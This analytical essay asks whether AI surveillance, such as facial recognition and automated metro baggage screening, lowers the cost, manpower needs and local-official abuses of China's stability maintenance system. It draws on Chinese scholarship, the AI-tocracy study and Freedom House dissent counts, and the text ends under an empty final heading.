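# Does AI free China's stability maintenance system from its cost and manpower limits?

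## The stability maintenance trap and how AI might end it

Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is the Chinese party-state's policy of preventing and suppressing protest, petitioning and other visible unrest. The word also covers the offices, police and contractors that carry it out. The policy grew out of the leadership's alarm at the nationwide protests of 1989, and since the 1990s it has been a top duty of government at every level, alongside economic growth. Most of the people it deals with are farmers who have lost land, residents whose homes were in the way of a development, or workers whose employers never paid them, rather than dissidents.

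Around 2010, several Chinese scholars argued that stability maintenance had become a trap because it cost more each year, needed ever more people, and left grievances that fed the next protest. Chinese police have since added networked cameras, face recognition and software meant to predict trouble. These tools could free the state from the trap or make it worse, depending on what the trap consists of.

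### Who does the work, and what they stand to lose

The Communist Party's Central Political-Legal Committee directs China's police, prosecutors, courts and state security, and includes a leading group for stability. *The Machinery of Stability Preservation* (Xu and Li, 2011), by two reporters for the magazine *Caijing*, traces the system from Beijing down to the villages. In Yun'an, a farming county in Guangdong with 317,000 inhabitants, the county stability office had about 20 permanent staff and an emergency team of more than 200. Each of the county's eight towns had an office of more than ten people, and each of 121 villages and neighbourhoods had its own centre. Of some 6,700 people on the public payroll, more than 1,800 worked on stability in some way. According to *The Dilemma of Stability Preservation in China* (Feng, 2013), no other major country has set up offices of this kind at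 all levels of government.

Much of their effort goes into petitions. Chinese law lets citizens take complaints past local officials to a higher office, and in the last resort to Beijing. Petitions help the central government check on local officials, but they also threaten those officials, because social order falls under what officials call the "one-vote veto". As Feng describes it, a single failure to keep order, whether a protest or a petition to a higher level, can cancel an official's good results in everything else and prevent a promotion.

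Xu and Li describe one result of this from March 2011, during the annual session of China's national legislature. Officials from the city of Changsha wanted eleven petitioners out of Beijing, so they put them on an unlicensed 19-seat bus with 17 escorts (three petition officials and 14 security guards). The driver headed for Hunan without stopping for the night. After 17 hours the bus hit a truck, and eight people were seriously injured. When one of the petitioners got home, local officers took him to the "Carefree Mountain Villa" and kept him there until the session ended.

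### How the trap works

In April 2010 sociologists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led by Sun Liping, published *New thinking on stability maintenance*. The report is best known for its figure of 514 billion yuan, the 2010 budget for internal security. That budget had risen by 16 per cent in 2009 and rose by another 8.9 per cent in 2010, which brought it level with defence (Ching 2010, *To stem social unrest, Beijing should learn to watch less, listen more*). The report also found that stability maintenance could take up as much as 15 per cent of a province's spending in the north-eastern rust belt.

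The report's argument is more about how disputes escalate than about how much money is spent. They begin as ordinary disputes over land, housing or wages, with no political content. *Costs of maintaining stability in China* (Kelly 2010) repeats the report's example of a developer who wants a site and residents who want a fair price. The authorities do not let the residents bargain as a group, so the residents have no equal voice. The courts are not much help either. When many similar complaints pile up, local governments routinely order district courts to stop hearing them, according to *China's unstable stability* by the Chinese journalist Li Datong. The residents then protest or petition, which turns the dispute into a matter of stability.

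The official in charge now has to consider the veto. He can send people to intercept the petitioners, detain them, or pay them to be quiet. Interception and detention leave the original complaint unresolved and add a new one about the treatment. Payment has a subtler effect, which the Tsinghua group stressed. People notice that a bigger fuss brings a bigger settlement and that patience brings nothing, so the next person with a grievance starts by threatening stability.

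According to Feng, township and county governments have to raise part of their stability money themselves, usually from fines for breaking the family-planning rules, income from village land, and fees and "donations" from local firms. A county might take land from some villagers to pay for calming others, even though land seizures and family-planning enforcement were common causes of rural unrest.

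Yu Jianrong, a political scientist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the resulting order "rigid stability". In *Maintaining a Baseline of Social Stability*, a speech to Beijing lawyers in December 2009, he said he had coined the phrase that year with an engineering term in mind. In his account, the goal of rigid stability is to preserve the Party's monopoly on power, whereas a constitutional state aims to preserve its laws and lets governments come and go. Rigid stability treats strikes, demonstrations and even lawful petitions as threats, and it relies more on force, ideology and control of organisations than on courts. Yu told the lawyers that Chinese society was stable for the time being and that no local leader dared oppose the centre, but he argued that a rigid structure can look firmer than a Western democracy until it breaks. A 2012 essay of his, translated in The China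 Story's *China's Rigid Stability*, describes a vicious cycle in which the harder local governments work for stability, the less of it they have.

Spending and protest rose together, which fits this cycle, but the joint rise doesn't show which caused which, since a government that faces more protest will spend more on policing. The protest counts are also uncertain. *Rising Central Spending on Public Security and the Dilemma Facing Grassroots Officials* (Xie 2013) cites counts of "mass incidents", the official term for collective protests, that climb from 8,700 in 1993 to 127,000 in 2008. Ching gives 87,000 for 2005, the last official figure at the time, and about 90,000 a year from 2007 on, a number Yu got from a private source.

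According to Xie's account of police finance, county police in the poor provinces of Qinghai and Ningxia covered 40 per cent of their spending with fines in the 1990s, and pursuing those fines brought them into conflict with residents. From 2003 the central government increased funding to end this practice, but protests kept growing, which suggests that a shortage of funds was only part of the problem.

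*Interest articulation, social stability and public governance* (Gui, Yin and Nie, 2020) models the trap formally and shows how payments can keep residents quiet without removing their grievance. A local government chooses the size of a project, p, between 0 and 1. It gains p, and the residents, whose number is set at 1, lose p each. Petitioning has a cost σ, which is spread evenly across residents from 0 to θ. The chance of success equals the share of residents who petition, I. A resident is therefore better off petitioning than staying silent when I × p is greater than σ, and if p is greater than θ, everyone petitions.

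The government then buys people off in stages, starting with those who find petitioning hardest, because they settle for the least. Each group that drops out lowers the remaining petitioners' chances, so they settle for less too. Paying in stages costs (p − θ)/2 in total, while paying everyone at once would cost p − θ/2. With p = 1 and θ = 0.5, that is 0.25 instead of 0.75. The residents have lost 1 between them and got back a quarter of it. They are quiet, but in what Gui and colleagues call "silent anger", and the next petitioner can draw them back in.

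### Money, manpower and the agent problem

The stability maintenance system faces three different limits, and a technology could relax one without relaxing the others. *摒弃压力维稳 规范政府角色* (Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, 2010), which records what a dozen or so Chinese experts agreed on at a symposium that June, touches on all three. It describes heavy burdens of money, materials and manpower, and adds that pressure from above drives some local governments to act abusively and others not to act at all.

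The best-known figure on the system's cost, that China spends more on public security than on its military, needs careful interpretation. A rebuttal in the state outlet Huanqiu, *官媒:中国公共安全支出超军费不用大惊小怪*, objected that the state budget has no line for stability maintenance. It said the public security line that foreign reporters quote also covers ordinary policing, firefighting and action against smuggling, and that public security spending exceeds military spending in Germany, Britain and Japan too. The objection is fair, and independent work partly supports it. *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (Greitens, 2017) found that between 1992 and 2012 domestic security spending did not grow as a share of all government spending and was not necessarily high by international comparison. It also found that the places with the most acute threats often had the most difficulty paying.

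On the other hand, the official budget line leaves out much of the money counties raise for themselves, and it does not count village cadres who spend their days on petitioners as police. So 514 billion yuan is best read as a rough estimate of spending on the whole security apparatus in 2010, of which stability maintenance was a large but unknown part. Actual spending that year was about 552 billion yuan, according to a Jamestown Foundation table of official statistics, and the budget for 2017 was 1.24 trillion.

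Manpower is a separate limit because so much of the work requires officials to be physically present. Li reports that in October 2007, the month of a Party congress, Hebei province alone sent 5,000 officials to Beijing to stop petitioners, and that the provinces together sent as many as 100,000. The head of one local court told Xu and Li that all his young male judges took turns doing this work in Beijing. Judges can't hear cases while they wait outside petition offices, and many petitions come from unheard cases.

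The agent problem is the gap between what rulers want and what the officials, police and contractors who act for them do in their own interest. Beijing wants to know where discontent is building and wants its subordinates to deal with it quietly, but the subordinates want a clean record. According to figures that Xu and Li obtained, people from Song County in Henan went to Beijing to petition 25 times in the first three months of 2007, but only one of these incidents ended up on the register that the authorities used to compile their rankings. The county official who gave these figures told his colleagues to pay whenever someone petitioned, because a payoff was "only an economic expense" while failing to pay would damage a political career.

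A Beijing security company, Anyuanding, held contracts with departments of 19 provincial-level governments to intercept petitioners, and the going rate for keeping a person under control was 200 to 400 yuan. Xu and Li describe how liaison offices, security firms and petition officials all sought to protect and enlarge what they call the "stability-preservation pie".

Yu told Liang and Gao (2010), in *Escaping the Stability Quagmire Starts with Desensitization*, that local governments could use the policy as leverage over Beijing, because higher levels had to forgive illegal acts that subordinates committed in the name of stability. The information reaching higher levels also became less reliable. In an essay on the translation site Chinascope, Sun Liping complains that villages misinform townships and townships misinform counties, all the way up to the State Council, China's cabinet.

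### Two expectations of AI

One view holds that AI removes all three limits. A camera with face recognition can spot a known petitioner in a railway station, without sending two or three officials on expenses. Software can read millions of messages, more than any number of clerks could. Once the state has built the system, adding another person costs little. The saving is largest where the system catches trouble early, as figures from Yun'an county show. The county paid its village offices 50 to 100 yuan for each incident they settled on the spot, while its deputy Party secretary put the cost of a single petition case in Beijing at 20,000 yuan or more. All the rewards the county paid in 2010 came to about the cost of one such case.

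AI surveillance might also be more reliable than local officials, who can be bribed or hide problems to protect their promotions. If camera data go straight to the capital, a county can no longer hide 24 incidents out of 25. The Tsinghua group complained that a closed bureaucracy gets no honest feedback on its policies. With good data, the central government could get that feedback without a free press or elections. It could identify developers who cheat residents or employers who withhold wages, and intervene before anyone boards a train to petition the capital. In this scenario, AI would reduce both grievances and the cost of containing them.

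The opposing view is that AI adds to the existing system a techno-security complex, a network of security agencies, local governments and suppliers that gain from continued spending on surveillance technology. On this view, cameras do not replace human watchers, and they also need people to install, repair and replace them and to check the alarms they produce. Ching recounts that China's police minister described a six-layer security net for the Beijing Olympics. Video monitoring was one layer, and patrols and neighbourhood and workplace surveillance continued alongside it.

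The way the state funds policing has a similar effect. Xie notes that under the 2003 reform, counties could spend the extra money from higher levels of government only on buildings, vehicles, weapons and other facilities, and had to fund investigations themselves. Such rules give police chiefs good reason to buy equipment whether or not it saves labour. The suppliers then have their own business interest to defend, worth much more than Anyuanding's. The local officials who used to lose petitioners' files may also be the ones who decide whose names go into the database.

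Under both views, AI makes each act of surveillance cheaper. The views differ on whether officials use AI to replace people or to work alongside them, and on who controls the data it records.

### Why cheap watching need not be cheap security

The unit cost of control is what the state pays to watch, check or stop one person once. The total security bill is everything it spends on domestic security, including wages, equipment, maintenance, contractors and payouts. The unit cost can fall steeply while the total bill stays level or rises.

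Suppose a city spends 10,000 yuan a year to watch each of 1,000 people, or 10 million yuan in total. New software cuts the cost per person to 2,000 yuan. If the city now watches 5,000 people, it still spends 10 million. If the software also requires a maintenance contract of 2 million a year, the total rises to 12 million. The state saves money only if the lower cost per person more than offsets the cost of watching more people and paying for the system.

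There are reasons to expect the list to grow. The one-vote veto punishes an official for missing a protest but not for watching harmless people, so a longer list protects him at little risk to himself. In the China Story essay, Yu describes a fixed habit of mind among officials, "always tighten, never loosen". The rulers may not regard the result as a failure, since they get five times the coverage for their money. But getting more control for the same money does not mean they have escaped rising costs.

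The same caution applies to the cheap incidents in Yun'an. A village office could settle a quarrel for a 100-yuan reward because the county already had more than 1,800 people working on stability, and the reward did not include their wages.

### Four tests

Any case of automated policing can therefore face the same four questions.

1. Does the total bill fall? The count has to include equipment, upkeep, contractors and payouts, and it should look at security's share of the budget as well as the sum in yuan, because a growing economy can carry a growing police force.
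2. Does headcount fall? Regular police are only part of the answer. A city that hires fewer officers and more auxiliaries, guards and neighbourhood watchers has moved its manpower problem somewhere else.
3. Do officials lose room to serve themselves? The thing to look for is whether they can still hide incidents, choose targets for private reasons, or steer contracts to friends, and whether anyone above them finds out.
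4. Do grievances fall? A drop in protests cannot settle this. The evidence has to come from the disputes themselves: whether workers get their wages, whether residents get a fair price, whether a court will hear them.

A cheaper system could pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, as the model of Gui and colleagues shows. In the model, if a unit of compensation hurts a local government at least twice as much as a unit of project benefits it, the government keeps its project just small enough that no resident finds a petition worthwhile. That size is θ, which rises as petitioning gets harder. When θ is 0.5, each resident loses 0.5, and there are no petitions or payouts. If surveillance raises θ to 0.8, the government enlarges the project to 0.8 and each resident loses 0.8, but there are still no petitions or payouts.

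## Facial recognition, police hiring and protest in Chinese cities

The main statistical evidence that AI replaces police labour in China comes from four economists. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments buy facial recognition after unrest, whether it then prevents further unrest, and how the contracts affect the companies that win them. A secondary finding was that police departments recruited fewer officers after buying the software. The contract records end in 2019 and the unrest records in 2020, so the study covers cameras and face-matching software from before the time of large language models.

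### What the economists counted

Beraja and colleagues counted contracts, incidents of unrest and new software by quarter in each prefecture, the tier of government between province and county.

The contracts come from a Finance Ministry database of almost three million government purchases between 2013 and 2019. Beraja and colleagues matched these against a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software, which gave them 28,023 contracts with public security bodies. These bodies include police departments, border units, stability maintenance offices and "smart city" offices. One contract, from August 2018, required a supplier to build a face recognition system covering at least 30 million people for a police department in Heilongjiang.

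For unrest they used GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news articles around the world. It gave them 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these are protests in the ordinary sense. The rest are demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The total is about 1,300 events a year, or about one per cent of the 127,000 mass incidents counted for 2008, so the study covers only the small share of unrest that reached the news.

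Chinese firms have to register new software and major upgrades with the industry ministry, and these registrations are the measure of innovation. A neural network sorted the products into government and commercial ones with a median accuracy of 72 per cent, so the totals are more reliable than the split between the two.

In *AI-tocracy*, the first draft of the study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) took their staffing data from job listings for police officers on the website of OffCN Education Technology, a private company offering recruitment services for the public sector.

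### Police buy more after unrest

A simple comparison between cities would mislead, because big, rich cities have more unrest and also buy more software. The economists therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares each prefecture with its own past and with what happened elsewhere in the same quarter. In simplified form, the equation is:

AI purchases (next quarter) = β × unrest (this quarter) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

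The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as size or a history of unrest. The quarter effect removes anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a Party congress. The controls account for differences in local income, population and government revenue. The regression then tests whether a prefecture with more unrest than usual buys more software than usual three months later.

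More unrest goes with more contracts. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events, goes with an increase of 0.199 standard deviations in contracts (β = 0.199, standard error 0.043). One standard deviation is about 3.5 contracts, so the increase is roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so a few very restless places account for much of the variation. Purchases were slightly higher just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then faded. This timing suggests officials were reacting to unrest more than preparing for it.

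A third factor could still cause both the unrest and the procurement. A factory closure, for example, might bring workers onto the street and also prompt the city to spend on technology. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that arose from the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious connection to police procurement. They used an algorithm to find the combinations of 18 weather variables and a marker for days with unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, β rose to 0.377 (standard error 0.084).

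That larger figure calls for some caution. Weather alone predicts local unrest poorly, so the method depends on days with unrest elsewhere. The selected combinations also changed between versions of the study, and in the 2021 draft they involved hail, gusts and snow depth. The algorithm also splits the data at random. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.241, which is close to the plain estimate and probably the better figure to use. The direction of the effect looks reliable with either figure.

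Unrest also led to camera purchases, with a coefficient of 0.436 (standard error 0.084). In raw numbers, 18 more events are associated with about 5,500 more cameras in the following quarter, so any savings from the software come with a large amount of new hardware.

### What the purchases do to later unrest

Measuring whether the software works is harder, since restless places buy more of it. If unrest stays high after a purchase, the software may have failed, or the city may have had worse problems to begin with. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking whether the same protest-prone weather leads to less unrest where the police already own more AI. They estimated:

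unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × protest-prone weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + the same effects and controls

In a prefecture with an average AI stock, the effect of protest-prone weather on protest (β₂) is 0.918. The interaction between weather and AI stock (β₃) is −0.227 (standard error 0.115), so the effect is 0.691, about a quarter smaller, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. The interaction is on the edge of statistical significance. With all the controls included, it is −0.266 (standard error 0.125) and somewhat more significant.

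The result is stronger for AI and cameras together. A one-standard-deviation increase in the two combined reduces the weather effect from 0.911 to 0.342, while cameras without the software have no detectable effect. This makes sense if there were too few people to watch the footage.

But in the same regression, prefectures with more of this combined equipment had 0.246 standard deviations more unrest in average weather. Together, the two coefficients imply that better-equipped places have less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to protest than average. The likely reason is that restless cities buy more equipment, which the method does not fully correct for. The evidence therefore supports the claim that facial recognition dampens sudden peaks of unrest, but it does not show that well-equipped cities are calmer overall.

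Several checks support the weaker claim. AI that schools, hospitals and public banks bought made no significant difference (−0.044, standard error 0.030), so the result does not simply reflect modern, well-run local governments. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather. Neither did the promotion prospects of the city's leader, even though the one-vote veto is supposed to strongly motivate ambitious officials.

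The checks cannot rule out bias in the news data. Police who can identify everyone in a crowd may also be good at keeping reporters away from it, in which case recorded unrest would fall more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats show similar patterns although they differ in political sensitivity. This is a reasonable but partial defence for the 2010s.

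Even if the whole effect is real, we would still not know what happened to the grievances. The mechanisms the economists mention are picking out new faces in a protest, tracking suspicious people and deterring others from joining. None of these gets a worker his unpaid wages, and in the petitioning model of Gui and colleagues, they would only make petitioning harder.

### Fewer recruits, more desk jobs

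The published article reports that police hiring was significantly lower one year after a department bought AI, and that desk jobs made up a significantly larger share of the new posts. The article's coefficients are in an online appendix, but the tables in the 2021 draft give −0.069 (standard error 0.029) for hiring and 0.025 (standard error 0.011) for the share of desk jobs.

The draft uses a scale that behaves like a logarithm, so an estimate of −0.069 means that doubling the number of AI contracts is associated with about 5 per cent fewer recruits. The average prefecture signed about seven public security AI contracts a year and hired 59 police officers. There, seven more contracts a year would mean about three fewer recruits, and the share of desk jobs would rise by slightly less than two percentage points.

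These numbers are small and rest on a weaker design than the results on unrest. The draft's hiring regression has no weather instrument. It compares departments over time and adjusts for local revenue, but a department that has just bought software may still have less money left for salaries, so hiring could fall even if the software replaced no one's work. The shift towards desk jobs is some evidence against this reading, since a department short of money would not obviously choose analysts over patrol officers. The shift better fits the economists' own explanation that software takes over some of the watching and leaves people to interpret what it finds.

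Slower hiring also need not reduce headcount, since a force that recruits 56 people instead of 59 still grows if fewer than 56 leave. The listings also leave out neighbourhood watchers and the suppliers' technicians. The study therefore shows slower recruitment into one part of the system, but not whether total headcount fell.

The study provides much less evidence on total cost, because Beraja and colleagues counted contracts and cameras but did not compare their cost with the wages saved. If the average prefecture kept its purchases at double the usual level for ten years, then on the draft's estimate it would have about 30 fewer officers than otherwise and would have paid for about 70 extra contracts, plus upkeep. Whether this saves money depends on prices that the study doesn't report. The desk officers probably cost more as well, because their jobs require better qualifications.

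### The loop between the regime and its suppliers

In the second half of the study, Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first government contract from a public security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They call such contracts politically motivated, but acknowledge that they infer the motive from the timing.

Two years after the contract, these firms had produced 10.7 more software products than they otherwise would have (standard error 3.7), an increase of almost half. Of these, 3.5 were for government customers, 5.1 were for commercial ones, and the rest had no clear customer. Before the contract, the firms had not been growing faster than others. The contract brings revenue and can bring access to police data. A company that trains its software on the faces in a city's camera network can use what it learns in a product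 for shops.

How much of this is specific to police work is less certain. Police suppliers produced 9.8 more products (standard error 3.4) than firms that got their first contract from another kind of agency in a place with similar unrest. After adjusting for firm size and contract value, the difference shrinks to 4.0 (standard error 3.8), so it could be zero. Beraja and colleagues consider that adjustment too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. When they use the weather to measure unrest, the adjusted difference is 4.1 and statistically significant. Police contracts from calm places also raised commercial output, by a similar or slightly smaller amount, which suggests that having the police as a customer matters more than the political motive behind the purchase.

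The suppliers also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Beraja's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, list a follow-up paper by the group on the export of surveillance technology.

The economists infer a cycle from these results, which MIT summarizes in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. The software reduces later unrest, which strengthens the regime, while the contract gives the supplier money and data. The supplier then develops better products, which the police can buy when unrest recurs. Because the rulers need the inventors, they have a reason not to seize what they build. Fear of such seizure is one reason economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation.

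Beraja and colleagues show that government contracts lead AI firms to develop more software and that AI reduces unrest, but they do not test whether the additional software reduces unrest any better than the old software did. If it doesn't, the industry could grow without making the regime more secure.

Spending in this loop should level off if the software prevents unrest, because purchases follow unrest and fall back within a few quarters. For spending to keep growing, something else has to drive it, such as new economic shocks, officials' fear of the veto, or the suppliers' interest in continued spending. The economists do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry.

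As in the stability maintenance trap, every outbreak of unrest in this loop leads to more spending. But escorting petitioners out of Beijing works only once, while software can be used again at the next protest and may improve in the meantime. This is an advantage for the state, though it does not necessarily reduce total spending.

### Protest since 2022

The economists have put their data in a public archive, so others can rerun the estimates, but the data do not cover the years after 2020. The most useful public record for recent years is the China Dissent Monitor, run by Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights. Since June 2022 it has collected cases of dissent from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, using a machine-learning tool from the non-profit Doublethink Lab. Most are gatherings in public places.

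Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 9* (2024) reported a 27 per cent rise in dissent events for the third quarter of 2024. The annual count rose 44 per cent, from 3,704 in 2024 to a record 5,343 in 2025, according to *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026). *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) then counted 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The most recent figure, for July to September 2026, is 948 events, which is more than in the previous quarter but 33 per cent below the same months of 2025, as 吳 (2026) reports in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

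| Period | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2023 | about 5,300 | 279 |
| 2024 | 3,704 | 309 |
| 2025 | 5,343 | 445 |
| January to June 2026 | about 1,470 | 245 |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | 316 |

The two approximate figures in the table come from subtracting one running total from another, and Freedom House sometimes adds older cases later.

The causes of the protests resemble those of 2010, when scholars described the trap. Workers led 54 per cent of the events in the last quarter of 2025, many of them over unpaid wages. Such protests rise every year before the Lunar New Year, and in the four months before the 2026 holiday there were 60 per cent more of them than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 homeowners were the largest group, at 36 per cent, ahead of workers at 24 per cent and rural residents at 18 per cent. In the third quarter workers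 were again the largest group, at 44 per cent, and more than half of their protests came from construction sites.

Land disputes also remain a source of protest. 吳 reports more than 1,100 protests over land seizures and forced relocation since June 2022, with a roughly fivefold increase between 2023 and 2025, and links them to local governments' dependence on income from land.

The homeowners' disputes used to be mainly with developers who left flats unfinished, but by the second quarter of 2026, 55 per cent were with property-management companies, typically over fees or the use of shared maintenance funds. Chinese law allows residents to form owners' committees to deal with such matters, but Freedom House finds that management companies and local authorities often obstruct them. This situation closely resembles the Tsinghua group's example of the residents and the developer.

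None of this directly contradicts the AI-tocracy study, because facial recognition could have prevented many protests in 2025 while an increase in unpaid wages caused even more. But the rise in protests shows that years of buying the technology had not removed the causes of protest or made people too afraid to gather.

### Fewer protests or fewer videos

Freedom House attributes the fall in 2026 to online censorship, so the fall is weak evidence of a late success for AI policing. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that from March to June there were 50 per cent fewer posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, than in the year before the campaign. A similar campaign in early 2024 also led to a lasting drop in what people outside China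 could see.

A fall of 45 per cent to 846 events implies about 1,540 events in the second quarter of 2025. If censors had hidden half of all events in 2026, the comparable number would be about 1,690, a rise of 10 per cent. That assumption is extreme, because one protest often produces several posts, so half the posts can disappear without half the events disappearing, and Freedom House has other sources besides Douyin. The true change probably lies between a fall of 45 per cent and a rise of 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether protest fell or rose.

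Censors delete posts about some protests more often than others. Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from June to December 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared. Posts were most often deleted if they were about petitioners or about injured people and their families, came from Beijing or Xinjiang, or showed officials detaining or beating protesters. Stability maintenance is most active in these cases, so the counts are probably least reliable where it matters most to know whether surveillance has worked.

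Better detection can also raise the count. If the search tools improved between 2022 and 2025, or if more people started filming their protests, part of the increase in those years came from better coverage. The list of past issues in Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* also shows no separate quarterly issue between July to September 2024 and July to September 2025. Still, better detection would not easily explain why wage protests peak before every Lunar New Year, or why disputes moved from developers to management companies. The mix of causes and the seasonal pattern are probably more reliable than the totals.

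Individual cases show how suppression can make a protest grow, which the totals cannot show. In the second quarter of 2026, activists in Chongqing discovered that a local man had been adopting cats and dogs to torture and kill them. A few dozen people protested, and on 8 June a larger crowd gathered outside his building. The police detained some of them that day, which brought out more people, and the protest continued until a crackdown on the morning of 11 June. Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or, as here, to animals brought hundreds of people onto the streets, and it says early suppression was a typical reason such protests grew.

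Protests like the one by pet owners in Chongqing are difficult to prevent with facial recognition. The software can find known petitioners at a station and identify people in a crowd afterwards, but the pet owners had no record of protest that would have put them on a list. Once they had gathered, the police still had to go and remove them.

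## Automated screening at metro gates and the industry around it

Beraja and colleagues had to estimate from job listings whether police software replaces people. At metro security checks, the effect can be counted more directly, because metro companies know how many people they employ to watch the X-ray images of passengers' bags. In the older arrangement, every X-ray machine at a Chinese metro entrance had its own employee watching the images. Software can now do much of this work.

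Screening is easy for AI, though. Screeners look for knives and petrol, while most stability maintenance deals with people with complaints. Success at the gate is therefore weak evidence that software can replace the officials who handle petitioners.

### The size of the system

*Security Gates of China*, a 2026 essay from the Czech research project Sinopsis, estimates that about 90 million people pass through a security check in China each day. The estimate is based on a year's metro, rail and air trips, although the essay's own figures for these add up to closer to 105 million a day. It counts passes through a gate rather than separate people, since one person may go through two to five checks in a day. It does not include checks at hospitals, courts, offices and shopping malls.

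Sinopsis puts the number of screeners at 1.1 to 1.3 million. It lists about 130,000 in metros, 150,000 on the railways and 77,464 in aviation, so most of them must work elsewhere. The median wage is around 4,500 yuan a month, and annual turnover is 60 to 80 per cent.

The industry's output is about 120 billion yuan a year, or 0.09 per cent of GDP. Labour accounts for 94 billion, equipment for 19.5 billion, and projects abroad for the remaining 6.5 billion. Without the foreign projects, labour makes up 83 per cent of the total, so there is a lot of spending that AI could cut. These figures can only be rough, because Sinopsis also says no public account totals the spending.

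### From one watcher per machine to a control room

The first reduction in image reviewers came mainly from networking the scanners. Zhang Sen and Yu Min, in *Design of New Security Inspection System for Urban Rail Transit* (2021), pointed out that some reviewers had little to do because each was assigned to a single machine, even when few passengers came. Their system sends the images to a shared pool of reviewers, who take whichever bag comes next. Guangzhou Metro tried it at Canton Tower station before a planned extension to new lines.

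*Staffing for Centralized Image Interpretation in Urban Rail Transit Security Inspection* uses a queueing model to estimate the staff needed for Line 3 of the Suzhou metro. The pool needs at least seven reviewers at peak hours and three at other times, respectively 30 and 70 per cent fewer than before. Over an 18-hour day, the reduction is 58 per cent.

AI then cuts the number of images that reach the pool. Xiong, Jin and Zhang (2024), engineers at Guangzhou Metro and its design institute, propose the following sequence in *Research and Design of an Intelligent Judgment Mode for Urban Rail Transit*.

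1. The X-ray machine sends its images of the bag to a server.
2. A program checks for dangerous liquids. If it finds one, it alerts the staff at the gate, who open the bag.
3. The software then checks for banned or unfamiliar objects. If it finds none, the bag goes through, though reviewers may still look at a sample of such bags.
4. If the software identifies a banned object with more than 90 per cent confidence, the gate staff open the bag. If its confidence is lower, or the object is unfamiliar, a human reviewer decides from the image.
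5. The gate staff record what was really in the bag, and this record becomes training data.

On one Guangzhou line, 71.54 per cent of items were clearly safe. Another 24.42 per cent were liquid containers, which metro rules required staff to check, and 4.04 per cent were possibly banned items, mostly tools, knives and lighters. Very few of the liquids or suspect items turned out to be banned.

Xiong and colleagues apply the design to an unnamed city with 1,400 checkpoints and 200,000 bags in the busiest 15 minutes. With one reviewer at each checkpoint, the city would need 1,400 reviewers. A pooled reviewer with some help from AI needs two seconds per bag, so the city would need 200,000 × 2 ÷ 900, or 445 reviewers at once. With more advanced AI, it would need 413 if people still check almost everything the software has cleared, 54 if the software makes almost no mistakes, and eventually none.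 Pooling therefore saves about 955 reviewers, and the more advanced AI saves at most another 445.

The later stages are projections that depend on better software than the paper documents. In a station trial that Xiong and colleagues cite, the software missed 3.5 per cent of banned items. Their comparison also understates the cost of AI. It compares 900,000 yuan for four servers with 336 million yuan in reviewers' wages over ten years, but leaves out the network, upkeep and the staff at the gate.

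### What the staffing figures show

According to Sinopsis, Guangzhou Metro has cut its image reviewers from over 2,400 to fewer than 70, a fall of 97 per cent. Sinopsis is the only source for this figure, and it does not say when the cut happened or whether the reviewers lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

A cut this large is technically plausible. In the model of Xiong and colleagues, moving from one reviewer per checkpoint to nearly faultless software cuts the number of reviewers by 96 per cent. Pooling alone would not achieve that. If the Guangzhou figure is right, software there must be clearing most bags without a person looking at the image.

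But the saving is small on a national scale. Xiong and colleagues assume that a reviewer costs 60,000 yuan a year. At that rate, employing 2,330 fewer reviewers saves about 140 million yuan a year, or 0.15 per cent of what Sinopsis says the country spends on screening labour.

Sinopsis reports that the number of civil aviation screeners fell by 1,132 in 2025. Its starting figure for that fall matches the Civil Aviation Administration of China's *2024 年民航行业发展统计公报* (2025), which counts 78,596 screeners and aircraft guards at the end of 2024. Sinopsis calls the fall the first in the history of Chinese aviation security, but the official aviation bulletin for 2022, on the website of China's Ministry of Transport, records an earlier drop of 1,201.

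| Year | Screeners and aircraft guards | Change | Change in air passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73,137 | −1,201 | −43% |
| 2023 | 74,635 | +1,498 | about +140% |
| 2024 | 78,596 | +3,961 | +16% |
| 2025 | 77,464 | −1,132 | +5.5% |

The 2023 figures are derived from the 2022 and 2024 bulletins. The passenger column shows airport traffic through 2024 and passengers carried by airlines in 2025.

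The number of screeners fell in 2022, when the pandemic had emptied the airports, and again in 2025, when airlines carried 770 million passengers, more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's civil aviation sector achieves steady growth in 2025* (2026). In 2025 there were about 7 per cent more passengers per screener than in 2024. AI may be part of the reason, but so may the faster lanes for registered passengers, which shortened their checks by 45 per cent in 2024, according to the aviation authority. Even after the 1.4 per cent fall in 2025, there were more screeners than in 2023.

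### The work that stays at the gate

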